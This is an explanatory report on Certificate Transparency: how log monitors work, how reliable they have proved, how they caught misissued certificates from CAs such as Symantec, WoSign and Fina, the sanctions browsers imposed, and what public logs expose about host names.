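Every transparency log needs somebody to read it. The original plan for Certificate Transparency assumed that domain owners would monitor the logs themselves, but *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most ordinary owners use a monitoring service instead. The protection therefore depends on a few companies whose work nobody is required to check.

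### What a monitor does

A monitor repeats the same routine for every log it follows:

1. It fetches the log's newest checkpoint and verifies the signature.
2. It downloads every entry added since its last visit, rebuilds the tree and compares the root with the one in the checkpoint.
3. It parses each certificate and indexes it under the domain names inside.
4. It looks for names that fall under its customers' domains.
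5. It merges duplicates, then alerts the owner or adds the certificate to its search results.

Ayer's monitor caught the flipped bit in Yeti 2022 by doing the second step. *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors* (Meller, 2026) lists the same check among the features of a new service. A monitor that skips this check can still find certificates, but it won't detect a mismatch between a log's entries and its tree.

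The owner of shop.example.com needs to see certificates for that name, for any name beneath it, and for \*.example.com, which also covers it. A monitor has to ignore capitalization in domain names because browsers do. Duplicates are common because a CA sends each certificate to several logs, and often sends the final version as well as the precertificate.

### The cost of reading everything

Let's Encrypt alone was often issuing ten million certificates a day in late 2025, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs it. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare Radar's count of 10.94 billion logged certificates in the first quarter of 2026, or about 120 million a day. Let's Encrypt made up 54 per cent of that count, several times what it issues, so the count must include duplicate entries. Allowing for these, all CAs together probably issue somewhat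 under 20 million certificates a day.

*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much data a domain owner would have had to download to read the logs in 2018. After June of that year, the logs that mattered to browsers gained 7.8 million entries a day. At an average of 5.93 kilobytes each, these added 44 gigabytes a day to the more than 15 terabytes already there. Li and colleagues thought this was more than most owners could handle. If entries are still about that size, reading every copy in 2026 means downloading roughly 700 gigabytes a day.

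The hardware is affordable for a specialist company. MerkleMap's database held about 100 billion rows in 20 terabytes when Transparency.dev's *Merklemap* described it. Five or six processor cores could take in 5 to 8 million entries an hour, while about a million new certificates appeared each hour. Willison's *Merklemap runs a 16TB PostgreSQL* (2025) reproduces a comment by Pierre Barre that each copy of the database ran on hardware costing about 28,000 euros. SSLMate's database takes up 51 terabytes. The one behind crt.sh, probably the best-known search site, takes up 68 terabytes before compression, and its operator keeps a primary copy and seven replicas.

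### Who runs the monitors

CAs, security companies and hosting companies pay for most of this. Sectigo, a CA, runs crt.sh free of charge. Companies such as SSLMate, Censys and Report URI sell searches or alerts, and Cloudflare includes alerts in every plan. These services were open in 2026:

| Service | Operator | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | Sectigo | Free search, direct database access and news feeds |
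| Cert Spotter | SSLMate | Search and alerts, free up to a limit |
| Censys | Censys | Search, with a small free allowance |
| Certificate Transparency Monitoring | Cloudflare | Free email alerts for Cloudflare customers who turn them on |
| Report URI | Report URI | Alerts for domains that customers list |
| CertObserver | CertObserver | Free search and paid alerts |
| MerkleMap | MerkleMap | Search of old-format logs |

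CT-Observatory closed in September 2018, and Sun and colleagues listed Google's public search page as suspended. In January 2026 Google also shut its mirrors of old logs, after Valsorda copied them to the Internet Archive (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*). Facebook's monitor, which opened in December 2016 according to Transparency.dev, lets logged-in users search for certificates and subscribe to alerts.

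Browser makers also read the logs. Google's monitor, Monologue, checks whether logs follow Chrome's rules. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling its alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours, according to Acer. Mozilla reads the logs to compile CRLite, the compressed list of revoked certificates that Firefox uses. Neither project tells domain owners about unexpected certificates.

Crt.sh shows that a free service can be unreliable. It numbered certificates with 32-bit integers and stopped taking new entries when the numbers ran out, a problem its developers had foreseen more than two years earlier (*Log monitor stopped, and Upcoming Changes*). Database corruption stopped it again on 13 December 2023 (Sectigo, *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress*, 2023). In late 2024 it fell behind by 760 million entries. Goessens noticed that some final certificates took a week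 or more to appear, although their precertificates were already there (*Backlog on monitored logs ?*, 2024). Sectigo cleared the backlog around the end of April 2025, with the help of faster storage.

A year later, users on Let's Encrypt's forum found that certificates issued after about 30 April 2026 were again missing from crt.sh (*Crt.sh not updating*). The site had mostly caught up by the end of May, when Sectigo announced a new database in *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) but gave no completion date. The company wrote that it kept the service running on a "best-effort basis" and that its replicas were freezing almost daily.

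Logs can also slow a monitor down. After Sectigo fixed its hardware in 2025, crt.sh's only remaining backlogs came from logs that limit how fast one reader can download. In April 2026, the Mozilla engineer John Schanck reported the same trouble with logs run by DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia, in the thread that began with *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026). Certificates with SCTs only from those logs reached Mozilla's CRLite slowly, if at all. Static logs were much easier to keep up with, but Valsorda found that Let's Encrypt was the only CA spreading its certificates evenly across the usable logs. Most of the others favoured logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

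MerkleMap chooses not to read static logs, which carried 17 per cent of all entries by mid-2026, according to TechnologyChecker. Its users miss little as long as every certificate must also have an SCT from an old-format log. Rob Stradling of Sectigo said in April 2026 that Apple still required this, but Google had proposed in November 2025 to drop the requirement. Once a browser does so, an attacker targeting that browser's users could log a rogue certificate only in static logs, and MerkleMap would miss it.

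### Whether monitors find every certificate

Li and colleagues ran the first systematic test of monitors. On 27 October 2018 they searched five of them (crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, Google and Facebook) for certificates covering 6,000 websites, the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 chosen at random from the top million. They pooled the results, about three million certificates, and found that none of the five monitors had returned a complete set for every domain. Sun and colleagues later put the share of missing certificates at 12.6 to 52.3 per cent, depending on the monitor.

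The result alarmed readers, including Kimura (2023), who asked in *Reliability of Monitors* whether anyone had a remedy. Ayer replied that he had corresponded with one of the researchers in 2019 and found basic errors. He said the researchers had read only the first page of Cert Spotter's multi-page results and had queried an undocumented experimental address. Some of the "missing" certificates came from CAs that browsers did not trust. Many others were precertificates that Cert Spotter omits on purpose because it returns the final certificate. He wrote that the researchers never produced a certificate that browsers would accept and Cert Spotter lacked. Ayer sells Cert Spotter, but his objections are specific, and he offered to release the emails.

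Sun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, designed a "watcher" that checks monitors against one another. They added Entrust's search service to the original five and queried all six about nearly 4,000 domains daily for 52 days, from 25 January to 16 March 2020. The pooled results contained 964,050 different certificates. The watcher discarded 94 of them because only one or two services had returned them, and treated the rest as the complete set. It kept another 571 that only one or two services had returned, because these were so new or short-lived that slower services might not have listed them yet.

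| Service | Missing on at least one day | Never returned | Delay before late certificates appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0 | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 19,939 | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 3,007 | 15 days |
| Cert Spotter | 32.2% | 0 | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 517,837 | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 384,560 | 4 days |

The percentages overstate the problem for some services. Most of Cert Spotter's missing certificates came from failed queries for two large domains, ondemand.com and cisco.com, on two days in February, and the service reported an error each time. The certificates missing from crt.sh were all just delayed. Sun and colleagues matched precertificates to certificates by a method Ayer had criticised, but this can't have distorted Cert Spotter's result much, since the service eventually returned everything.

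Entrust and Facebook both missed certificates. Entrust read only the logs that Google ran, cut off results at 5,000 and treated capital and small letters as different. It found none of the 1,428 certificates with mixed-case names, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" from anyone searching for the ordinary spelling. Facebook lost certificates when it split long results into pages. After Sun and colleagues reported this, Facebook fixed the fault but capped results at 10,000, oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates.

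The delays matter as much as the gaps. Nearly all logs added certificates within minutes, so an owner's wait depended mainly on the monitor. At Entrust's speed, most of the 47-day certificate lifetime due in 2029 could pass before the owner saw the certificate. The study could not count certificates that all six services missed, because they would not have been in its reference set. Its figures are also nearly seven years old, so the accounts of crt.sh's backlogs are a better guide to 2026. They suggest that delay is still the usual failure.

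Certificate Transparency does not require monitors to prove that they have reported everything. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposed an extension that would let subscribers verify their notifications, but it was built on version 2.0 of the standard, which browsers never adopted. Treitz and Künnemann showed that signed receipts, of the kind they had modelled for auditors, would let a domain owner prove that a hired monitor had seen a rogue certificate and failed to report it. Owners could test a monitor at random this way, or use several monitors to check each other. For now, an owner's only recourse is whatever the monitor's contract promises, as Matt Palmer told Kimura, and users of a free service have none.

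### Adoption and broken websites

Early studies of Certificate Transparency examined whether it would work without breaking the web. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) checked certificates from passive traffic records and active scans for signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) with invalid signatures. It found 16 such certificates from four CAs, 12 of them from GlobalSign, whose software had changed the order of the names between the precertificate and the final certificate. The order has no meaning, but changing it invalidated the log's signature, which covered the original order. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (2019) measured the errors Chrome users encountered as Google extended its Certificate Transparency requirement, and reported wide adoption with little breakage.

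Since then, breakage has come in bursts, when many CAs make the same mistake at once. On 15 March 2023 Sectigo moved its Sabre log to new software and configured it with the signing key of a test log, so for 20 hours Sabre returned SCTs that no browser would accept. A CA could have caught this by checking the signature before copying the SCT into a certificate. *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) reports SSLMate's search of its copy of the logs for certificates from all 35 CAs that had used Sabre in those hours. Twelve CAs, including DigiCert and Microsoft, had not checked, and together they had submitted 153,694 precertificates. Six had rejected the bad SCTs. SSLMate could not find final certificates for the other 17. Sites hosted by Cloudflare kept working because Cloudflare tests each certificate and, if it lacks enough valid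 SCTs, gets more from other logs and sends them during connection setup.

The 16 CAs that chose the wrong logs in December 2025 fit the same pattern. In January 2026, a reader told Ayer in a comment on agwa.name that Safari had rejected a GoDaddy certificate for the same reason. In both incidents, someone who had already paid to copy the logs could identify the CAs at fault within days.

### Alerts that nobody reads

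Even a complete and prompt alert is useless if the owner ignores it. When Cloudflare began emailing customers about new certificates in 2019, it said it would report every possible match to be cautious (*Introducing Certificate Transparency Monitoring*). Most of the matches were certificates that Cloudflare itself had ordered for the customer, since its certificates renew up to six times a year and it also keeps backups. On Let's Encrypt's forum, one user recalled that the early emails did not mention who had ordered the certificate, so some customers thought they were under attack (*Certificate Transparency Search Resources*). Others stopped paying attention, including one who turned the alerts off and told Cloudflare, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end". The shorter certificate lifetimes due by 2029 would have multiplied the emails.

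On 13 August 2026, Cloudflare began leaving certificates it had ordered itself out of its alerts (Cloudflare's *Changelog*, 2026). By then, more than 650,000 domains had alerts turned on. Yang and Nakarikanti explained in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that this had been hard because one Cloudflare system orders certificates and another reads the logs, and the second could not tell which certificates the first had ordered.

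To avoid alerting twice, the log reader already computed a fingerprint that is the same for a precertificate and its final certificate. Storing that fingerprint with each order would not have prevented all false alerts, because the CA sends the precertificate to the logs and not to Cloudflare. The ordering system could compute the fingerprint only once the final certificate arrived, and the log reader would often see the precertificate before then and find no matching order.

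Cloudflare chose to recognize the certificates it orders by their public keys, which it knows before the CA logs anything. It generates a new key pair for each certificate, so the key identifies a single order. The ordering system now stores a hash of the public key before it contacts the CA. The same key appears in the precertificate and the final certificate, so the log reader can compute the hash from either one. Cloudflare alerts the customer only if the hash isn't on record. Certificates that a customer buys elsewhere and uploads still trigger alerts, because Cloudflare did not generate their keys.

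Filtering by public key is also hard to abuse. An attacker who copied one of Cloudflare's public keys into a rogue certificate would avoid the alert, but could not use the certificate without the matching private key, which only Cloudflare holds. If Cloudflare instead ignored every certificate from the CAs it normally uses, an attacker could escape notice by tricking one of those CAs. The filter would fail if somebody stole the private key. It would also miss a certificate ordered through Cloudflare by somebody who had broken into a customer's account, since the order would look genuine.

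A rogue certificate can have the same domain, CA and format as a routine renewal, so a monitor can't tell them apart by reading the log. It has to compare each entry with the domain owner's record of what they ordered. DigiNotar's automated test made the same kind of comparison from the CA's side. Cloudflare could automate the comparison because it orders most of its customers' certificates, so it has the record. But Feisty Duck reported that Fina CA issued twelve unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025, and Cloudflare overlooked them.

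## How wrongly issued certificates were caught

In 2015 Google spotted an unauthorised certificate for its own domain in the logs, as the designers of Certificate Transparency had intended. The case eventually led every major browser to stop trusting Symantec, then a leading certificate authority. In most of the later cases that investigators documented in detail, someone other than the domain's owner noticed first, and the logs supplied only part of the evidence.

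### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a Symantec brand, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an Extended Validation certificate, the only kind that Chrome then required certificate authorities to log, and it appeared in logs run by Google and DigiCert. Google announced the discovery four days later in a post by Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec said the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google saw no sign that users were at risk but still blocked its key in Chrome.

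Symantec then reported 23 test certificates covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* by its engineer Ryan Sleevi (2015). Google passed them to the other root programs on 6 October. Six days later, after another audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

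Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of failures whose accuracy Symantec confirmed, dates the practice back to April 2009. Some of Symantec's testers had old tools that let them order certificates without review, and staff who should have checked applicants sometimes skipped steps for colleagues. Symantec dismissed three employees.

The logs exposed the first wrongly issued certificate and enough others to show that Symantec's count of them was wrong. Most of the total came from Symantec's own records, because CAs did not yet have to log ordinary certificates. Sleevi thought that logging them might have exposed the problem sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, two years before it required the same of other CAs.

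The second discovery came entirely from the logs. On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, all with the word "test" or "example" in their details. According to *Issue T*, Symantec's account of the affair, 127 of them were Symantec's, and its Korean partner CrossCert had issued them all. Some were for example.com, whose owner had not authorised them. Ayer found the problem while using the sample query on Cert Spotter's home page, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*. The oldest certificates dated from January 2010, seven years before anyone objected.

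The logs did not show how this had happened. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. Symantec said that it supervised its partners through their annual audits, but CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. The audit of another partner, Certsuperior, had described an insecure network and untrusted staff with access to certificate issuance. Mozilla concluded that only luck had kept CrossCert's failures from occurring at the other partners too. More than half of the 15 confirmed problems on Mozilla's list came to light through Symantec's own disclosures or audit reports.

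The browser makers settled on a plan in July 2017, and Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced it more widely that September. They withdrew trust in stages so that websites had time to change their certificates:

1. Chrome 65 rejected anything that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017.
2. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, rejected certificates issued before 1 June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the ones most at risk.
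3. Chrome 70, due in October 2018, rejected the rest.

The date in the second step was the day Symantec's compulsory logging began, and outsiders could not fully list the certificates issued before it. Firefox followed a similar timetable. Symantec sold its CA business to DigiCert (The SSL Store, *Official*, 2017), which offered the customers free replacement certificates. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert (2018) estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of the million most popular domains still needed one a month before the final step.

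Ayer later caught a smaller CA, the French company Certinomis, in a similar way. In 2018 a Cert Spotter alert led him to an unauthorised certificate it had issued for test.com. A search of the logs turned up more, and Mozilla stopped trusting the company.

### WoSign's false dates and hidden purchase

In June 2015 Stephen Schrauger, who administered med.ucf.edu at an American university, mistakenly applied for a certificate for www.ucf.edu as well, and the Chinese CA WoSign approved it. He then tested the flaw on GitHub, where controlling an ordinary user's page was enough to get a certificate for github.com itself. He reported only the GitHub certificate to WoSign, which revoked it and fixed the flaw but did not search for other wrongly issued certificates. The university's certificate was still unrevoked more than a year later.

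Mozilla's rules required WoSign to report the mistake, but it did not. GitHub's security team alerted Google on 17 August 2016 (Whalley 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). A week later Mozilla opened a public inquiry with a message, *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*, in which Markham (2016) pointed out that WoSign's audit had not mentioned the mistake. The audit did record 1,132 certificates that broke a different recommendation, but WoSign (2016) explained in its account of the incidents that it had reported those to the auditor itself. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, told the inquiry that few auditors would have found the original mistake because it was too technical.

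The inquiry soon turned to a more serious matter, backdated certificates. CAs had agreed to stop signing certificates with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers planned to enforce the ban by checking the start date in each certificate. But the CA chooses that date, so it could sign a forbidden certificate in 2016 and date it 2015.

The researcher Thijs Alkemade had found a sign of this by accident in July 2016. He was testing a new automated service from StartCom, an Israeli CA, when it gave him two SHA-1 certificates signed by WoSign and dated 20 December 2015. WoSign then published its 2015 certificates in a log, and Alkemade found dozens more with the same date.

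Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* presents evidence that WoSign backdated certificates. The times on one type of SHA-1 certificate fell within Chinese working hours, with a dip at lunch, so WoSign's staff evidently issued these certificates by hand. The exception was 62 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December, whose times were spread across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it unlikely that the staff had worked around the clock that Sunday, and concluded that WoSign had created the 62 certificates later.

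Six of the 62 were Extended Validation certificates containing SCTs that logs had signed 10 to 28 days after the dates on the certificates. Of WoSign's 898 Extended Validation certificates with SCTs, only these six had a gap of more than 51 hours. A CA can't get an SCT before it has prepared the certificate's contents, so the SCTs were cryptographic evidence that the dates were false. WoSign admitted that these six and Alkemade's two were improper, and blamed delays and a software bug for the six. It said it had issued the other 54 in 2015. The evidence that those were backdated came from patterns in the published certificates. WoSign eventually admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group. That figure matches Mozilla's 62 plus two more that Mozilla traced to StartCom.

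Those two belonged to Tyro, an Australian payments company that usually bought from other CAs. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and a new one from StartCom appeared in a log the next day. The new certificate was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom had closed its website for an upgrade. The log entry proved only that the certificate existed by 8 June, since anyone may log an old certificate late. Mozilla relied on the coincidences that a genuine date would require. Tyro would have had to choose an unfamiliar CA six months early, while that CA's website was closed, and then leave the new certificates unused until its old ones expired.

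Mozilla also learned that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom. Company papers, which a Hebrew-speaking lawyer checked, showed that WoSign had taken full ownership on 1 November 2015 through firms in Britain and Hong Kong. The certificates supported this. The first hexadecimal digit of WoSign's serial numbers was always between 1 and 6, a pattern that the code WoSign said it used did not produce. StartCom's serial numbers began to show the same pattern on 18 December 2015. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the weekend in Israel, to Saturday and Sunday.

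Both companies denied the backdating and the purchase until the evidence was overwhelming, according to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). Mozilla, Google and Apple all withdrew trust. Mozilla and Google rejected certificates issued after 21 October 2016, but Mozilla had to rely on the dates WoSign wrote in them. It warned that it would remove both CAs immediately and permanently if it found more backdating. In the discussion that Markham had opened, Matt Palmer proposed using the earliest SCT as the real date, as Google now does when it distrusts a CA, but most certificates had no SCTs at the time.

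### Two cases from November 2024

In late 2024, a certificate for google.com turned up under Brazil's national root, ICP-Brasil, which only Microsoft trusted. *ICP-Brasil*, Hochstrasser's report on Mozilla's tracker, noted that Google's DNS records allow only Google's own CA to issue certificates for the domain. A program that checks certificates against the technical rules also found three errors. In *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* on Unmitigated Risk, Ryan Hurst, who once managed Microsoft's system for updating trusted roots, called the certificate a likely attempt at interception.

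He was wrong. Other commenters noticed that the certificate named Google Pay Brasil, a Google company, and that Brazil's payment system requires certificates from this root. A later comment, evidently from Google, explained that an internal miscommunication had led its monitoring staff to treat Google's own legitimate request as a mistake. The certificate was still faulty, and Microsoft and Mozilla both blocked it before the CA revoked it. The CA never commented in the report.

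IdenTrust caught its own mistake that month without the logs, although Cloudflare later cited the case as an example of negligence. IdenTrust (2024) reported that on 4 November an employee approved a certificate renewal before anyone had confirmed who controlled the domain. A supervisor spotted the mistake the next day and told the customer not to request the certificate. The customer's automated system requested it 22 minutes later and received it. IdenTrust discovered this the following day and revoked the certificate less than 19 hours after issuing it. Its software had let staff approve requests from an old interface without the domain check, and critics objected that the company took until February 2025 to fix this.

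### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. From February 2024 onwards, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for that address. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for between nine and 103 days.

Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its systems and that somebody had entered the wrong address. Several details would have looked suspicious to anyone who read the certificates. They named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and mostly unregistered domains such as test11.hr. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the sequence of events that September, in UTC:

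| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Somebody posts about a possible unauthorised certificate on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its security reporting service and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives and misjudges a second report |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team notices a report on a public mailing list |
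| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:13 | Fina begins revoking the remaining certificates |

The certificates had been in the logs for up to 18 months. Cloudflare, which runs both logs and a monitor, listed three reasons for missing them. Its alert system did not work for certificates that contain an IP address. Even if it had, staff could not have reviewed every alert because Cloudflare had not filtered them well enough. And because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains. The filter it introduced for customers in August 2026 addresses the noise.

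Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require SCTs, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 to look up names do not, so they could have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs. An attacker would still have needed a certificate's private key, control of the victim's traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, but said it would probably not see an interception close to the victim.

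Zhang (2025) reported three valid certificates to Mozilla's policy list in *Incident Report*. Within two days, other participants had found one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several others with private addresses or spaces in their domain names. Fina had about 201 unexpired certificates in all (Unmitigated Risk, 2025), few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. Hurst also pointed out that an attacker can search the same logs for careless CAs to target.

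### A gap in a CA's private records, 2026

CAs must also keep private records of how they issue each certificate. In 2026 the CA Certainly found during its annual audit that entries for 5,868 certificates were missing from these records. According to djeffery's report on Mozilla's tracker (*Certainly*, 2026), Certainly had issued the certificates on 1 and 2 April during a capacity test, at 280 to 360 a second, and its event-logging system could not keep up. All but one were test certificates, and all had expired before Certainly reported the problem.

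No outsider could have found this gap, because the records are private. There is also no sign that Certainly issued a certificate for the wrong name. But the case shows that a busy machine can leave gaps like those in DigiNotar's records even when no one has broken in.

### What gave each case away

According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, Facebook announced in April 2016 that Certificate Transparency had helped it detect a breach of its internal policy. In December 2025, Ayer searched for CAs that had relied on unrecognised logs. He wrote on agwa.name that the search began after Arabella Barks posted about a single certificate from the CA Certum.

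| What gave it away | Case | Who noticed | What the logs contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named owner recognised it | Symantec's google.com precertificate, 2015 | Google | The discovery |
| | Facebook's internal breach, 2016 | Facebook | Help with the discovery |
| It broke a rule that a program can check | CrossCert's test certificates, 2017 | Ayer | The discovery, but not the cause |
| | ICP-Brasil's google.com certificate, 2024 | Hochstrasser | A public copy, but not who had ordered it |
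| | Certificates with unrecognised logs, 2025 | Barks, then Ayer | The list of CAs at fault |
| It contradicted other records | WoSign's backdated certificates, 2016 | Alkemade and Mozilla | Proof for six, patterns for the rest |
| | WoSign's purchase of StartCom, 2016 | Mozilla | Supporting evidence for the company papers |
| | IdenTrust's early renewal, 2024 | An IdenTrust supervisor | Nothing |
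| | Certainly's missing records, 2026 | Certainly | Nothing |
| A stranger stumbled on it | WoSign's university and GitHub certificates, 2015 | Schrauger, an applicant | Nothing at first |
| | Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, 2025 | A poster on Hacker News | Public copies of all twelve |

Google took at most four days to notice a wrongly issued certificate because it was watching for certificates in its own name and knew which ones it had ordered. When discovery depended on a stranger, browser makers took 14 months to hear about the GitHub certificate, and Cloudflare took 18 months to learn about the first one Fina wrongly issued. Programs can check every certificate against fixed rules without knowing anything about the owner, but they would pass a well-formed certificate issued to the wrong person.

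The cases arose from testing, carelessness or a CA's attempt to get round a deadline, and nobody has shown that an attacker used any of the certificates to intercept traffic. A careful attacker would avoid obvious signs such as the word "test" in a certificate. In *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to Sigsum's mailing list, Rasmus Dahlberg used the 1.1.1.1 case to argue that a working monitor is harder to set up than the design assumes. He also said that when he discusses DigiNotar, he always asks what would have happened if the attacker had been stealthier. The table can't show this because it includes only the certificates that somebody noticed.

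### Sanctions, and who could impose them

The mildest sanction is revocation, which only the issuing CA can carry out, so a domain's owner can only ask for it. The CA/Browser Forum's rules give the CA 24 hours or five days to revoke, depending on the fault, according to DigiCert (2024). Cloudflare wrote to Fina twice on 3 September, and Fina revoked the certificates the next morning. Browser makers can add a certificate to a blocklist without waiting for the CA, and Microsoft did so nearly nine hours before Fina acted.

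The heaviest sanction is distrust, and only a root program can impose it. Unmitigated Risk counted one such event about every 1.25 years. A CA's response to a mistake can matter as much as the mistake. Google dropped Entrust in 2024 after Entrust failed to revoke faulty certificates promptly, according to Entrust's competitor DigiCert. Google also withdrew trust from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese CA that mis-issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted requests to revoke them, as The Stack's *Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese, Hungarian CAs* reported.

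Root programs have also used intermediate sanctions. Google made Symantec log all its certificates. Mozilla proposed letting WoSign and StartCom return after at least a year if they passed a security audit of their code and put SCTs in every certificate, at least one of them from a log they did not control. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's failures.

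Distrusting a CA also hurts its customers, who have to replace their certificates. Browser makers tried to keep WoSign's existing certificates working, but many sites still had trouble, according to Ristić (2017). Google's final schedule for distrusting Symantec's certificates was significantly later than its first proposal.

Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, so they had no trust to withdraw, and Mozilla could do little more than invite Fina to file an incident report. Microsoft did trust Fina. It had also trusted the Brazilian root, despite a 2021 warning from Ayer that Tsai quotes in *Microsoft-Trusted ICP-Brasil Certificate for google.com* (2024). On Unmitigated Risk, Hurst criticised Microsoft for accepting many more CAs than its rivals without paying for enough oversight. Hurst also warned that European law could oblige browsers to accept CAs that member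 states approve, and Fina is on the European Union's list of approved providers. In September 2025 browser makers were still negotiating to keep those approvals separate from their own decisions about which CAs to trust.

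## What public logs reveal about the people and systems in them

Attackers can look for targets in the same logs that people search for careless CAs. A certificate lists the host names it covers, so anyone reading the logs can learn the address of a company's staff login page, test server or unannounced product within minutes. Chrome limits its auditing of logs to protect people's browsing history, but the host names in the entries have no such protection. Hicks (2023), in *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies*, noted that Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for removing sensitive details from log entries.

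Google replies in Chromium's guide to Certificate Transparency that researchers were already collecting most certificates by scanning the internet. But a scan finds only the servers that respond, and one server can host many sites whose names the researchers don't know.

### Usernames, customers and unreleased products

Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the domain names in nearly all public certificates known in May 2019. They looked for common American names and for the names of popular websites, and then examined the domains with the most matches by hand. Among their findings:

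- Seven websites that gave each user a subdomain had exposed more than 130,000 usernames.
- An IBM database service had built host names out of customers' email addresses, 5,861 in all. Nearly half belonged to IBM's own staff.
- A Microsoft security product put customers' names in its host names, which revealed more than 4,000 of them.
- The television company Discovery had certificates containing the word "samsungtv" eight months before it released its app for Samsung televisions.

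The dates in the logs can also reveal a site's growth. If each new user gets a certificate, a competitor can chart that growth by counting the certificates logged each day. More recently, people have searched the logs for unannounced OpenAI services, according to *Your Employee's Operational Incompetence*, a matt.sh blog post that harshly criticizes the company.

The logs also help people find hosts that are not in them. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues combined the most common subdomain labels from the logs, such as "mail", with domains they already knew, which gave 210.7 million candidate names. They looked up each one and repeated the test with random labels, because some domains answer for any name. After excluding those domains, they had 18.8 million names that existed. A large public list of host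 names contained only 1.1 million of them.

### Bots that follow the logs

Scheitle and colleagues also set up a honeypot, a decoy that records whoever contacts it. In April 2018 they began creating 11 subdomains with random 12-character names, which they published only in the logs. They ran the domains' name server, so they could see every lookup. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after the log entry. Web connections followed after about one to two hours for nine of the names and after more than a week for the other two. One machine, on a hosting network known for ignoring complaints, tried 30 ports, the numbered channels through which a computer offers services.

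Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis (2022) ran a much larger version, described in *Uninvited Guests*. Their 12 servers obtained 4,657 certificates over ten weeks from November 2021. Each name contained an unguessable random string followed by a word chosen to attract a particular kind of visitor. Some of these words imitated brands ("paypal-reviews"), some suggested software worth attacking ("wp-admin", "sql"), and the rest were fruits, vegetables and colours.

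The servers received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 IP addresses. The first request for a new name came after 5.9 minutes on average, and the fastest came after 12 seconds. Less than 2 per cent of the addresses also belonged to bots that scan the internet by IP address, so the logs had attracted mostly different visitors.

Much of the traffic was probably harmless. The largest group of addresses visited only the names that imitated brands, and almost 80 per cent of the visitors to those names sent a single request, as an anti-phishing service might. But 675 addresses tried to log in to decoy services for remote access and file transfer. Kondracki and colleagues also grouped visitors by the exact set of files they requested, and 105 of the resulting 539 campaigns included at least one request typical of an attack. The danger to a working site may be greater, because every decoy returned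 the same page explaining the experiment, so a bot looking for WordPress had no reason to continue.

Attackers don't always need the logs to find servers. During the experiment, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library, and attacks began across the internet. Kondracki and colleagues saw 181 addresses send the attack to their servers' IP addresses. Only three sent it to domain names from the logs, and two of those senders belonged to anti-abuse organisations.

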